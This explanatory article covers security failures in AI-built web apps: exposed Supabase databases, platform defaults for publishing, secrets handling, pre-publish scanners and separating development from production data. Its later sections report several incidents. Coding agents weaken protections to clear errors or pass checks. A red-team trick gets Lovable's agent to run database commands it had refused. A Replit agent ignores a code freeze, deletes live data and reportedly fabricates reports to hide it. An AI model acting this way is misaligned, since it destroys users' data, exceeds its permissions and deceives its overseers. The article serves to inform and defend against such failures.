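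Some of these databases had RLS switched on, but the rules were badly written. In others, the developers had treated the public key as if it were secret.

UpGuard blames coding agents that set up databases with configurations their users don't understand. This is plausible, but according to Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026), UpGuard's researchers stress that not all the exposed databases were necessarily AI-built. Nobody broke into Supabase's central systems. The count may be too low, because an app that kept its records in a table called "patients" could have escaped the search.

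Bil Harmer, Supabase's head of information security, told the news site TechCrunch that the company hadn't had access to UpGuard's research. According to Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026), he said Supabase's projects are "secure by default" and that the company shares responsibility for security with its customers. He also said Supabase notifies affected customers when it detects a problem.

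UpGuard specifically criticized Supabase's default, which turns on RLS for tables that a person makes in the dashboard but not for tables that software creates. Coding agents create tables through software, so the default protected the people who were probably most likely to know about the setting anyway.

In November, the German security firm Crissy Field reported on 159,041 Lovable projects taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase. The firm's researchers sent only read requests, using the public key that each site gives to every visitor. They could read records with email addresses on 7,403 sites, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. One service provider's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records, and a lifestyle forum exposed over 200,000 chat messages.

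In the same study, 24,664 sites returned database records without a login, but many of those records may have been public on purpose, such as a restaurant's menu or a clinic's opening hours. Even an email address can be a published contact address. So neither 24,664 nor 7,403 is a count of leaks. The sample also may not be representative of Lovable projects. It covers about 0.3% of the more than 50 million projects that Lovable reports, and sites that a web archive has found may differ from the rest.

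Lovable replied that this was a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. Supabase had already said its customers were responsible. Both positions are defensible, but together they leave the clinic owner responsible for a setting that neither company explained to her before she published.

### Supabase's new default

In April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer get automatic grants. The Data API can't reach a new table without these grants until someone grants access to it. The change became the default for new projects from 30 May, in a rollout over several weeks.

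Supabase explained that when it started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on RLS. Now agents and scripts also create tables, often without anyone reviewing the result. Press attention may also have contributed. 5min.at's *KI-Webseiten* reports that the newspaper DIE ZEIT found serious data protection flaws on almost half of 670 websites in German-speaking countries, and that Supabase began changing the settings for new projects after the paper contacted it.

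Supabase scheduled the same change to existing projects for 30 October 2026. It is unclear whether this happened on time, because in November its guide still listed automatic grants as the default on existing projects and described the change as under way. If the clinic's project dates from before the summer, the owner shouldn't rely on the scheduled date. She can make sure that "Automatically expose new tables" is off in Supabase's Data API settings.

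Even then, the change protects only tables the agent creates afterwards. Existing tables keep their grants, so an appointments table that was open in April stays open until someone fixes it. Supabase is explicit about this in the rest of its announcement, although one line in the timeline could suggest otherwise. The change also does not affect functions, so any role can still call a new function unless someone removes that permission separately.

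### What a closed default changes

Suppose the owner asks for a page where physiotherapists can keep notes on each visit, and the agent creates a table called `visit_notes`. Under the old default, if the agent forgot RLS, the page worked, but a stranger could also retrieve the notes. Nobody at the clinic would have had any reason to look for the mistake, and only a specialist could have found it. Under the new default, if the agent forgets a grant, the page fails, and the owner sees the failure as soon as she tries it.

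The weakness is in what happens next. When a grant is missing, the database's error message includes a hint with the exact command that would fix it, such as:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON public.visit_notes TO anon;
```

Supabase presents this as an advantage, because an agent can read the hint and correct itself. But if the table has no RLS, running that command lets strangers read every visit note. The hint names whichever role made the failed request, so if the page requested the notes before the physiotherapist had logged in, the suggested command would grant access to people without a login. The owner would see the error disappear, which looks like a successful repair.

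Supabase tells developers to apply the grant, RLS and the row rules together, and its published instructions for coding agents include all three steps. However, the database accepts the grant without the other two. Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a protection, and this error message makes such a fix unusually easy. How often agents do this under the new default is unknown.

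Supabase also offers a setting that turns on RLS by default. With that setting on, the page would show no notes after the grant in the hint until the agent also wrote a row rule. The agent could still expose every note by writing `using (true)`, but that would require a second mistake.

The new default probably helps most with tables that the browser never uses, such as those for internal logs, old data or features that never launched. Because no page requests these tables, no error appears that would prompt an agent to add a grant, and the tables stay closed. Under the old default, they were open to the Data API as soon as the agent created them.

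It also makes later checking easier, because a reviewer can search the project for every `grant` command and ask why each is there. The old automatic grants left no such commands to find.

The rules are stronger protection than an instruction in a prompt because the database applies them to every request, no matter what a visitor types. But the clinic's coding agent writes the rules, and if it has permission to change the database, it can rewrite them while fixing something else. The rules are therefore independent of the model only if the agent can't change them, and it usually can while it is building the software.

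### Writing down who may see what

The owner doesn't need SQL to decide who should have access. She can write the decision as a table, as she did for the cancellation fee, and give it to the agent before it creates anything:

| Information | Visitor without a login | Patient | Reception staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free appointment times | Read | Read | Read and change |
| Bookings | Nothing | Read their own | Read and change all |
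| Payments | Nothing | Read their own | Read all |
| Visit notes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row will prompt either the agent or the owner to ask about the physiotherapists, who need access but have no column yet. Patients cannot change bookings directly, so cancellations have to go through server code that applies the fee. Nobody can change payments from a browser, so server code does this after receiving a message from the payment company.

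If a "permission denied" error appears later, she can tell the agent not to run the suggested grant until it has named who needs the information, turned on RLS and written a rule that matches her table. Then she can have the agent or a helper repeat the direct requests from Anna's account, from Ben's account and without a login. Each "Nothing" in her table should produce a refusal or an empty answer, even when the database table contains a test record. If a stranger's request for visit notes returns even one row, the rule is wrong, even if the page works.

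## Logins, secrets and publishing settings handled by the platform

The clinic's coding agent writes the database's access rules and can usually rewrite them. Platforms can keep some other security decisions out of generated code. For example, a platform can build one login system and offer it to every app, so that agents don't have to write a new one each time. An agent that uses the shared system can't leave out the password check, because the platform has already written it.

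Leaving decisions to the platform works only when they are much the same in every app. Every login should check the password, and every payment key should be hidden from strangers. But a new table might hold a restaurant's menu, which should be public, or a clinic's visit notes, which shouldn't, and the platform has no information about which it is.

### Logins that the agent doesn't write

On Replit, the owner can put a sign-in page in front of a whole app. Replit checks each visitor before the app opens, without changing the app's code, so a mistake in that code can't remove the check. This would suit a staff rota but not the clinic's booking site, which new patients have to be able to open. Replit also offers a shared password for visitors without a Replit account, but a password shared by all patients wouldn't show whether Anna or Ben had logged in.

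The clinic therefore needs a login inside the app. Lovable's built-in backend includes one, along with a database and file storage. The agent connects the app to this login, so it doesn't have to write its own password check. That should prevent the fault that let people into the live app with only an email address. It should also remove any reason to keep a table of plain-text passwords, like the one UpGuard found at an immigration service. But an agent can still build a second way in alongside the managed login, as one did in the study by Deng and colleagues.

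Base44 locks the built-in table that holds an app's login data, so only the owner and people who help edit the app can open it directly. Apps often need to show names or other details from that table, and an older version of Base44's *Managing access* suggested a prompt for this. The prompt told the AI to copy the details into a new table where users could edit only their own profile, "but anyone can read it". That might be fine on a social network, but at the clinic it could expose a list of patients. The guide told readers to review the access rules afterwards, but that is the step non-coders are least able to do.

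### Where secret keys live

The clinic's app needs a secret key from its payment company to take payments and issue refunds. If the agent writes that key into the browser code, every visitor receives a copy. A secrets tool keeps the key on the platform's servers. When a patient pays, her browser sends a payment request to a server function. The function uses the key to contact the payment company and sends back only the result.

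According to Lovable's *Secrets*, the platform encrypts stored keys, passes them to the app's edge functions and never sends them to the browser. Replit also encrypts stored secrets, according to its own *Secrets*, and gives them to the app as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads while it runs. Bolt makes secrets available only to server functions and never displays a value after the owner saves it.

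All three platforms have another place for settings, where a key gets less protection. On Lovable, any value whose name starts with `VITE_` is visible to the browser. On Bolt, ordinary environment variables are stored in the project's files, and any that the browser code reads are included in the published site. Replit has a "Configurations" list for harmless values and warns users not to put keys there.

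A secrets tool can protect only the keys stored in it, and the agent may put a key in the wrong place. The owner can check this without reading code by asking for the name and location of every setting the app uses. If the app uses Stripe for payments, a setting called `VITE_STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` would be a reason to stop and ask.

She can also leak a key by pasting it into the project chat, which Lovable warns against. Hiding a key doesn't limit what the server function does with it. If anyone can call the clinic's refund function, a stranger can trigger refunds without seeing the key.

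### Who can open a newly published app

Base44 and Lovable describe quite different defaults in their own documentation, the current version of *Managing access* for Base44 and *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* for Lovable.

| Platform | Who can open a new app by default | How the owner restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Anyone | Chooses "Invite only", or limits the app to her workspace on a Business or Enterprise plan |
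| Replit | Anyone, if she built it in a personal workspace; a private group, if she built it in an organisation's workspace | Chooses another option before publishing; for a live app, she has to unpublish it first |
| Base44 | Depends on the type of app; anything that resembles a public site, such as a landing page, opens to everyone without a login | Chooses "Private", which requires a paid plan |
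| Netlify | Only the team, if the team has turned on "private by default" | Changes the setting for the team or for one project |

On Lovable, publishing takes two clicks, and according to the guide, the defaults work for most projects. The publish dialog has a line showing the current audience, but an owner can publish without opening that line.

With a private default, an app doesn't become public just because its owner never thought about the setting. The default no longer helps once she makes the app public on purpose, as the clinic has to. She could split the project into a public site for patients and an invite-only site for staff. But if both use the same Supabase database, a stranger could take the public key from the patient site and use it to request staff records from the database, so she would still need correct database rules.

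### The apps that RedAccess found

In May 2026, the Israeli security firm RedAccess reported how many private apps had ended up on the open web. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, and his team found the apps without breaking into anything. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host customers' apps on their own domains, so the team searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms (PPC Land, 2026, drawing on an article in WIRED).

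The search turned up 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which drew the researchers' attention. The best estimate is that about 40% of those 5,000 exposed sensitive data, though published accounts disagree. RedAccess's own article in The Hacker News (2026) reports that roughly 5,000 apps looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land relays similar figures from WIRED: more than 5,000 apps had virtually no protection, and close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) gives the impression that all 5,000 exposed sensitive data.

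The researchers were looking for exposed company apps, so that figure isn't the share of all AI-built apps that leak data. The firm looked closely at only a small part of the total, so dividing 2,000 by 380,000, which gives about 0.5%, doesn't produce a reliable rate either. It also searched only the platforms' own domains, and Zvi thinks thousands more exposed apps are probably on domains that customers bought themselves.

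Some of the apps resembled the clinic's. One hospital app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, patient complaints and staff schedules. Another contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. According to Zvi, a few apps would have let a stranger become an administrator and remove the others.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such data is real. WIRED couldn't be certain about the apps it reviewed, and Base44's parent company, Wix, pointed out that anyone can fill an app with invented records. RedAccess replied that it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps and they had confirmed the exposure. RedAccess sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, but Axios independently opened several exposed apps, including one that listed active clinical trials across the UK.

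The companies answered that customers choose whether their apps are public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "expected behavior" that people can open public apps, and added that users can change the setting with one click. Lovable described configuration as "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Base44's spokesperson argued that users have to switch off its access controls deliberately. The companies also complained about the disclosure. Masad claimed that RedAccess had given Replit only 24 hours' notice, and both Lovable and Base44 said they hadn't received the apps' addresses.

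Zvi answered that many builders don't know there is a choice to make. He told Axios that his mother uses Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about "role-based access". Joel Margolis, a security researcher who wasn't part of the study, told WIRED that these tools do what people ask, and that someone from a marketing team doesn't know to ask for security.

The platforms' own defaults weaken their argument. Apps built in a personal Replit workspace are public by default, and making one private takes more than a single click under Replit's current instructions. Base44 automatically makes some apps public with no login required, so their owners never have to disable anything, and it charges for private apps. Still, most people who publish a website want others to see it, so making everything private would annoy many of them. A platform could instead ask who should be able to open the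 app, with no answer selected in advance.

### Company sign-on, spending limits and templates

A company with many apps can use single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees log in to all of them with their work account. Once the company closes a departing employee's account, that person can no longer log in to any of the apps. Base44 lets a workspace owner require SSO for every app, including public ones, according to its *Enterprise SSO and app visibility*. The clinic would have to exclude its booking site, since patients have no work account. SSO would also let both a physiotherapist and a receptionist log in, but it doesn't control what each of them sees afterwards.

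Larger organisations can also restrict publishing. Base44 lets administrators decide which roles may publish and to what audience. Replit has a setting that stops apps going public by default, but it doesn't affect apps that are already live. On Lovable's Enterprise plan, an administrator may have to approve an app before it is published, though the clinic owner would be approving her own request. The approver sees a screenshot and a note from the builder, which help with deciding whether the app should be public but show almost nothing about its access rules.

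Spending limits cap the cost of a mistake. Lovable's closest equivalent is its credit balance, since apps that use the built-in backend need credits to serve requests. If a faulty page queries the database all night, the bill stops growing when the credits run out, but patients can't book in the morning. Someone could cause the same outage by flooding the site with requests. The balance doesn't limit bills from other companies, so the owner would need a separate limit with, for example, her text-reminder service.

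An approved template is a starting project in which someone qualified has already set up the login, private file storage and handling of keys. Because the agent doesn't have to create these parts itself, it is less likely to propose something like the public file storage that Koul and colleagues had to refuse. However, the agent can usually edit a template as freely as any other code, so the finished app may still be unsafe.

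### Whether a prepared environment beats an instruction

Koul and colleagues argue that telling an AI to be secure is much weaker than giving it an environment that blocks insecure work, because the AI may misunderstand an instruction or drop it when a user pushes back. They recommend loading a file of security rules into every session, starting from safe templates, and running automated checks that reject code that breaks the rules. The AI can ignore the rules file too, so they rely on the checks when it does.

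The article's evidence for this is weak. Koul and colleagues report that their video tool went from two near misses to a secure release for 150 users at a hackathon, but they had no comparison group that used only instructions. Many of the statistics they cite come from companies that sell security products, such as Aikido's claim that AI-generated code now causes one in five enterprise breaches.

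Other experiments support part of the argument. In tests with GPT-5.6 Terra and on BaxBench, a well-chosen instruction cut the rate of security flaws roughly in half, but many flaws remained.

A more direct comparison comes from *SupaPwn*, in which Pedhapati, Jaiswal and colleagues at the security firm Hacktron tried to reach other customers' data through Lovable's agent. The agent refused to run certain database commands, but after about an hour the researchers used a simple trick to get it to run them. They still couldn't read anyone else's data, because Lovable gives each user a separate database. This is only one case, but it is what Koul and colleagues would predict.

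A prepared environment protects only against mistakes that its designers anticipated. Secret storage and private publishing wouldn't stop the clinic's app from accepting a false payment report from a browser. The owner can tell the agent to make the app wait for confirmation from the payment company, so she has good reason to combine the environment's safeguards with her own instructions.

### When the platform itself has the flaw

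When a platform makes a decision for its customers, one mistake can affect all of them. In July 2025, Wiz found that outsiders could create accounts for private Base44 apps, including apps that were supposed to accept only company sign-on. They needed only the app's ID, which was visible in its web address. Wiz confirmed the problem in several companies' apps, some of which handled personal data and HR tasks. Base44 fixed it within 24 hours of the report, and its owner, Wix, found no evidence that anyone had abused it. Wiz also noticed that one of Base44's "private" options at the time still let anyone sign up.

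The Hacktron researchers later found a chain of weaknesses in Supabase itself that could have let one customer take control of other customers' databases in the same region. Pedhapati and colleagues report that Supabase fixed the problem within a day. According to Supabase's head of security, it affected only one in 160,000 databases, all on an old system that the company was already replacing.

Lovable's exposure in 2026 lasted much longer. From 3 February to 20 April, any Lovable user with the link to a public project could potentially read its source code and the builder's entire conversation with the AI, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). Lovable had removed that access during 2025, then accidentally restored it while working on its servers. Private projects weren't affected. But projects on the free plan had once been public by default, and many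 users thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app.

Researchers reported the problem from 22 February onwards. The outside firm that handled such reports closed them without telling Lovable's security team, because Lovable's outdated instructions described the access as intended. Lovable fixed the fault within two hours of a public post about it in April. The Stack (2026) quotes the researcher behind that post as saying that Lovable had protected new projects but left older ones open. Lovable has since removed public projects. If the clinic owner had pasted her payment key into the chat of a public project, she should replace it, since someone may have copied it.

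A flaw in a shared system can also be fixed for everyone at once. Base44 repaired its login without its customers having to do anything, whereas each owner of a readable database that UpGuard found may have to repair their own. The platform's login has probably had far more testing than one the clinic owner's agent would write, although it also gives attackers more reason to look for a flaw. She can't inspect either one, and the Lovable case suggests that she might not hear about a problem for months.

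### What only the clinic can decide

Even if every platform control works, someone has to decide whether the receptionist may read visit notes. The owner wrote "Nothing" for reception staff in her access table. But the receptionist may need to know that a patient can't climb stairs, so she can book the ground-floor room. The owner could put such practical needs in a separate field that reception can see, and keep the notes closed to reception. At another clinic, the receptionist might type up the notes and need full access, so no default could suit both clinics.

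The two roles in every new Base44 app, Admin and User, may not suit a receptionist. As a User, she gets no special permissions, so she may not be able to manage other people's bookings. As an Admin, she can use every area that the app restricts to admins, which may include the notes. The owner has to ask the AI for a third role and tell it exactly what reception staff may see. The owner should also be careful about inviting the receptionist to help edit the site, because Base44 makes editors Admins in the live app by default and lets them open its dashboard.

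Base44's "Act as a user" option lets the owner see the app as the receptionist would. She should test with a made-up receptionist and patient, because the app saves any changes she makes. If she can open the patient's visit note, either the rule or the receptionist's role is wrong. If she can't, the screens are hiding the note correctly, and a direct request from the receptionist's account would test whether the database blocks access too.

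## Automated security scans before publishing

A platform can check an app for common mistakes before it goes live, although it can't decide who should read the clinic's visit notes. Many platforms use a rule-based scan, which automatically checks code or settings against a fixed list of known faults, often in seconds. Unlike an AI reviewer, the scan should give the same result every time for the same app, and explanations from the model that wrote the app can't change its findings. But it finds only the kinds of fault that someone has written a rule for.

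### How the scans work

One method is to search the app's code for risky patterns. Suppose the clinic's server code looks up a patient like this:

```js
db.query("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If an app that stores patient records pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read every patient's record. A scanner rule can flag each place where code builds a database command this way. Semgrep, one of the tools behind Replit's Security Agent, matches such patterns directly in source code and supports more than 30 programming languages, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026).

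GitHub's CodeQL needs more preparation. It first turns the code into a database that includes a map of how data moves through the program, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026). A query can then follow a visitor's text from a form to a database command, even if the two are in different files.

Scanners can also compare the app's ready-made packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities, such as the CVE list. This requires no understanding of the app. The results can change even if the app doesn't, because researchers keep reporting new flaws in old packages.

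Secret keys are fairly easy to search for because many have a recognisable format. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the formats of common keys, including those of the payment company Stripe, and skips obvious placeholders. But it can miss a disguised key. In one app that Deng and colleagues examined, the project's instructions were for the agent to scramble an OpenAI key by shifting each letter one or two places, so that the key could supposedly be stored in public. The scrambled key began with `ul-qtpl-` instead of `sk-proj-`, which OpenAI's keys often begin with, so a search for the usual format would miss it. An attacker could easily unscramble it.

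A scanner can read the database's settings. It lists the tables and their row rules, then flags any table without row-level security (RLS) and any rule that is always true.

### What Lovable's Quick scan covers

Lovable's Quick scan runs automatically every time the owner publishes. It reviews the database's rules and settings, checks the app's packages for known vulnerabilities, and looks for an MCP server that works without a login. An MCP server lets AI systems use the app.

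Lovable (2026) launched this scan in June as the "basic scan", warning that it doesn't analyse application code for logic flaws. According to the current documentation, it also doesn't cover input handling, weak permission checks or exposed keys, which are left to the Deep scan, Lovable's AI review.

| Fault in the clinic's app | Does the Quick scan look for it? |
|---|---|
| The appointments table has no RLS | Yes |
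| A row rule lets everyone read all bookings | Yes |
| A package has a known critical vulnerability | Yes, with some exceptions |
| The secret payment key is in the browser code | No, but the Deep scan does |
| A server function sends any booking to any logged-in patient | No, but the Deep scan does |
| A row rule lets patients mark their own bookings as paid | Lovable doesn't list this, but the Deep scan looks for similar faults |
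| The cancellation fee starts at the wrong hour | No |

The second row improves on Lovable's 2025 scan, which, according to Matt Palmer, checked only that a row rule existed. The exceptions in the third row are vulnerabilities that Lovable has confirmed can't affect its apps, or that, according to an industry estimate, attackers are unlikely to exploit. Vulnerabilities below the critical level don't become findings either, though the owner can still see them in the project's list of packages.

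The scan may cover only a small part of the flaws that occur in practice. Deng and colleagues confirmed 339 access control flaws, and only one was in configuration. However, some of those in server code may have been database rules, which the Quick scan would read. Another 73 of the 1,186 flaws, about 6%, were supply chain failures, the category that includes vulnerable packages.

### What a clean result is worth

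A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a clean scan may change. Suppose 10% of apps lack an access rule that they need and, independently, 20% have a rule with the wrong logic. The scan catches 95% of the apps with a missing rule, catches none of the wrong rules, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 apps:

- 100 lack a rule and 200 have a wrong one. Since 20 apps have both faults, 280 apps (28%) have at least one.
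- The scan flags 95 of the 100 apps that lack a rule.
- The other 905 apps get a clean result, but only 720 of them have no fault.
- The remaining 185 have a fault, which is 20.4% of the apps with a clean result.

The same calculation in one line is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.204

A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 28% to about 20%. Even if the scan caught every missing rule, the chance would still be 20%. A second check that caught half of the wrong rules would lower it to about 12%. Once a scan catches most missing rules, a different kind of check, such as logging in as Ben and looking for Anna's booking, helps the owner more than a better version of the same scan.

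Nobody knows the real percentages, and the two faults may not be independent. If the same carelessly built apps tend to have both, a clean result is somewhat more reassuring than in this example.

### The education app with a backwards check

The education app that Taimur Khan examined in February 2026 is an example of wrong logic, because its access check refused logged-in users and admitted strangers. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) reports that six of the app's 16 vulnerabilities were critical and that the exposed records included 4,538 student accounts. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. Khan reported the problem through Lovable's support channel, but the ticket closed without a reply.

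A rule that looks for missing access checks would not flag this mistake, because the app had a check. To detect it, a scanner would need a way to determine who the check was supposed to admit. Superblocks, another app-building platform, says in its documentation that it leaves faults such as a skipped permission check to an AI agent, because they depend on the app's logic.

According to TechRadar, Lovable responded by pointing to its free scan before publishing. It is unclear from that response whether anyone had scanned this app, or whether the scan available at the time could have found a backwards check. The Quick scan, introduced four months later, doesn't read server code, so it would probably miss a backwards check there. Someone might have found the fault in minutes by opening the app's private pages without logging in.

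### How accurate scanners are on generated code

Scanners that do read the code still miss many faults. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two such scanners with human reviewers on 1,080 code samples that GPT-4o, now an old model, had written for 108 tasks. Each task tested for one weakness, which the reviewers found in 39% of the samples.

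| Scanner | Vulnerable samples it flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both in agreement | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that roughly 30% of the samples Semgrep passed were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all samples. A clean result therefore helped about as little as in the invented example. Almost half of Semgrep's alarms were false.

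CodeQL did much better in a smaller check. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 40 generated programs that disagreed with CodeQL on only three, with one false alarm and two misses. However, people had already inspected the CodeQL queries for this benchmark by hand and reported two errors, which the CodeQL team fixed, so the queries may have suited the tasks unusually well.

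Whole apps are a more realistic test. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write 12 web apps and confirmed 75 faults, 46 of them of low severity. Code scanners helped find 38 of the faults, tools that probe the running app helped find 33, and targeted manual tests helped find 16. Only 12 faults were found by more than one method. These numbers aren't detection rates, because there may be faults that every method missed.

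The worst fault was in a task-management app, whose code contained a secret that an attacker could have used to forge any user's login. Only manual testing confirmed that this attack worked. The most severe alert from the automated tools was false, so a builder who relied on severity labels would have started with a problem that didn't exist.

### Faults in how an app is packaged

Some faults are in the settings that control which files are published. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, in a debugging file that a packaging setting should have excluded. Ordinary tests wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the program worked correctly.

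Xie built VibeGuard to catch this kind of mistake just before publication. It looks for debugging files that contain source code, weak packaging settings, secret keys, private files left in the project, and risky packages. Xie tested it on eight artificial projects, seven with planted faults and one without. It detected every planted type of fault, made 17 correct detections and two false alarms, and correctly decided whether to block each project.

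VibeGuard's perfect detection rate probably wouldn't hold for real apps. Xie both wrote the scanner and planted the faults, and describes the rate as an upper bound. Still, the experiment suggests that a scan can be very reliable for faults that are simple to define, such as a private key in a folder about to become public.

### Publish gates and their defaults

A scan protects patients only if someone acts on its findings. A publish gate is a platform control that stops an app from going live until specified findings are resolved. VibeGuard's default policy, for example, blocks publication if there are any critical or high-severity findings, or more than five medium-severity ones.

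Lovable has a setting called "Block publishing with critical issues". It is available on every plan but off by default, except in new Enterprise workspaces that Lovable creates, according to Lovable's *Privacy & security settings*. The page recommends that every workspace turn it on.

Replit has a similar setting, "Block publishing of critical vulnerabilities", in the advanced publishing options. Replit's *Project Security Center* explains that when the setting is on, the owner can't publish an app with a critical finding until she resolves or dismisses it. When the setting is off, the app goes live and the finding stays available for review. Enterprise customers can require the setting for all their apps. Replit's guide doesn't give the default for everyone else, so the clinic owner should check the setting before she publishes.

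On Lovable, a builder who keeps the default settings gets a Quick scan each time she publishes, with a one-line result. She can publish even if the result reports a critical problem. Automatic repair is off by default, and her application code normally goes unreviewed unless she starts a Deep scan. Lovable told solo builders in its launch announcement that they don't need to know what RLS (row-level security) is, because Lovable "fixes what it can", but the same announcement describes automatic repair as opt-in.

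Replit scans an app before it is published, runs free checks for newly reported package vulnerabilities, and lightly checks the files that the agent changes for insecure patterns and secret keys. The fuller Agent security scan requires a paid plan. Sticklight, a smaller platform, warns the owner about critical issues when she publishes but always lets her continue with a "Publish anyway" button.

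Leaving gates off is defensible because they can block publishing by mistake. Some data is meant to be public, so a rule that gives everyone access may be correct, and a mistaken block could delay an urgent repair. But if the gate were on by default and the owner could dismiss findings, most such cases would take a minute to resolve. The clinic owner can turn on Lovable's gate herself, and she should for an app with patient records. The gate would stop her from publishing an open appointments table in a hurry, but it would not stop a backwards check that the scan missed.

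Dismissing a finding can affect later scans and code changes, because Lovable's agent records which findings the owner dismissed and why, and both the scanner and the coding agent use these notes. Lovable reports that this reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests. Fewer repeated false alarms would help the owner, but if she wrongly dismisses a real fault, the scanner may be less likely to raise it again. She can edit the notes if she realises her mistake.

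### When automatic fixes can be trusted

On Lovable, an app's owner can click "Try to fix all" or switch on auto-fix. With auto-fix on, the agent receives a few of the latest critical database and package findings with the owner's next build request, and tries to fix them while carrying out that request. Auto-fix doesn't cover Deep scan findings. Replit offers Auto-Protect, which is off by default. When it is on and a vulnerability appears in one of the app's packages, Replit's agent prepares and tests an update. The owner must then apply the update and publish the app again.

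After the model that generated the code makes a repair, a fixed check can test the result. This works well when the check measures exactly what has to change. For example, the scanner reads from the database whether row-level security (RLS) is on for the appointments table. If the agent falsely claims to have turned it on, the next scan will still flag the table. The scanner can also confirm a package update by reading which version the app uses.

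A fixed check is weaker evidence when the agent can satisfy it without meeting the owner's need. Suppose the scan reports that everyone can read the appointments table, and the agent replaces the condition `using (true)` with this one:

```sql
using (auth.uid() is not null)
```

The new rule admits anyone who has logged in. It would block strangers and pass a check that only looks for rules that are always true, but Ben could still read Anna's bookings. The rule may have been the agent's good-faith attempt at a repair.

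If the agent removes the secret payment key from the browser code, a new scan will find no key, but anyone who visited the site earlier may have a copy. The owner also has to get a new key from the payment company and cancel the old one, and a scan of her code can't confirm that she has done either.

Repeated repairs may also do harm. Andročec cites a 2025 experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed in which five rounds of AI-assisted refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%. Asking for security before the agent writes the code may be more effective. In Andročec's own study, six apps had 51 confirmed faults when the prompt didn't mention security and 24 when it ended with a general list of security requirements. The versions built with that list had no critical or high-severity faults. However, the model generated each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

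After an automatic fix, the owner should repeat her test as Ben, then log in as a receptionist to check that all the bookings still appear. Turning on RLS without adding row rules would clear the warning about the appointments table, but receptionists would see an empty calendar.

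## Separating development data from production data

The coding agent changes databases as part of its ordinary work, so it can damage the clinic's bookings even after a clean scan. If it tests its changes on the database that holds real patients' records, one bad command can destroy those records. The usual protection is to give the agent a separate database to work on.

### What separation requires

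Separation needs three things:

1. Two databases, one for development and one for production.
2. Two sets of credentials (the addresses, usernames and passwords that programs use to connect), with the agent holding only the development set.
3. A controlled way to repeat structural changes, such as a new column, in production.

An app usually reads its credentials from a setting, often called `DATABASE_URL`. The clinic's two copies might have these values:

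```
Development: postgresql://clinic_dev:password-one@dev-server/clinic
Production:  postgresql://clinic_live:password-two@live-server/clinic
```

The `DATABASE_URL` setting alone decides which database the app uses, so the code can be identical in both copies. According to *Environments*, documentation from the database company Prisma, a test version that reads this setting is separate from production only if it gets a different value. If someone pastes the production value into the development copy, the agent will be working on the clinic's real database, even though the clinic still has two.

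Separate databases also give little protection if the agent has credentials for both. In Clerk's *Automate Neon schema changes with Drizzle and GitHub Actions*, a tutorial for programmers, the developer adds a column to a test database, swaps in the production connection string and runs the same command again. An agent that has both strings could mix them up and run a development command on real patients' records, and its instructions would be the only safeguard against that mistake.

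A key to the whole hosting account is even more dangerous. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder who posts as lifeof_jer says a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted his company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one request to the hosting company. This is one party's account, but if it is accurate, the agent's key could delete both the data and the backups, so a separate development database would not have saved either.

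The general rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access the job requires. Bradley (2025), in *Replit AI*, points out that the rule applies beyond AI. When a developer can reach production from her own computer, the computer may catch a virus, or she may forget which database she is connected to.

### How Replit's agent deleted live data

In the best-known failure of this kind, Jason Lemkin announced on 18 July 2025 that Replit's agent had deleted his production database. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been building an app with the agent and posting about it almost daily. Two days earlier he had called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*.

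According to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent kept making changes, then ran destructive commands on a database with 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The app had only one database, used for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits it never imagined this was possible.

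80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* includes the agent's explanation that it ran `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. In many projects, a command with this name changes the database's structure to match the project's code, which can delete tables that aren't defined in the code. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, as is any model's account of its own motives, and it is also incomplete. If the database was already empty, this command didn't empty it, and if it wasn't, the agent had misread the result of a query.

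Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the deletion by inventing reports and user data, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also mentions fabricated test results, but describes all of this as reported, not established. SaaStr's later article accuses the agent of concealment but doesn't mention invented records.

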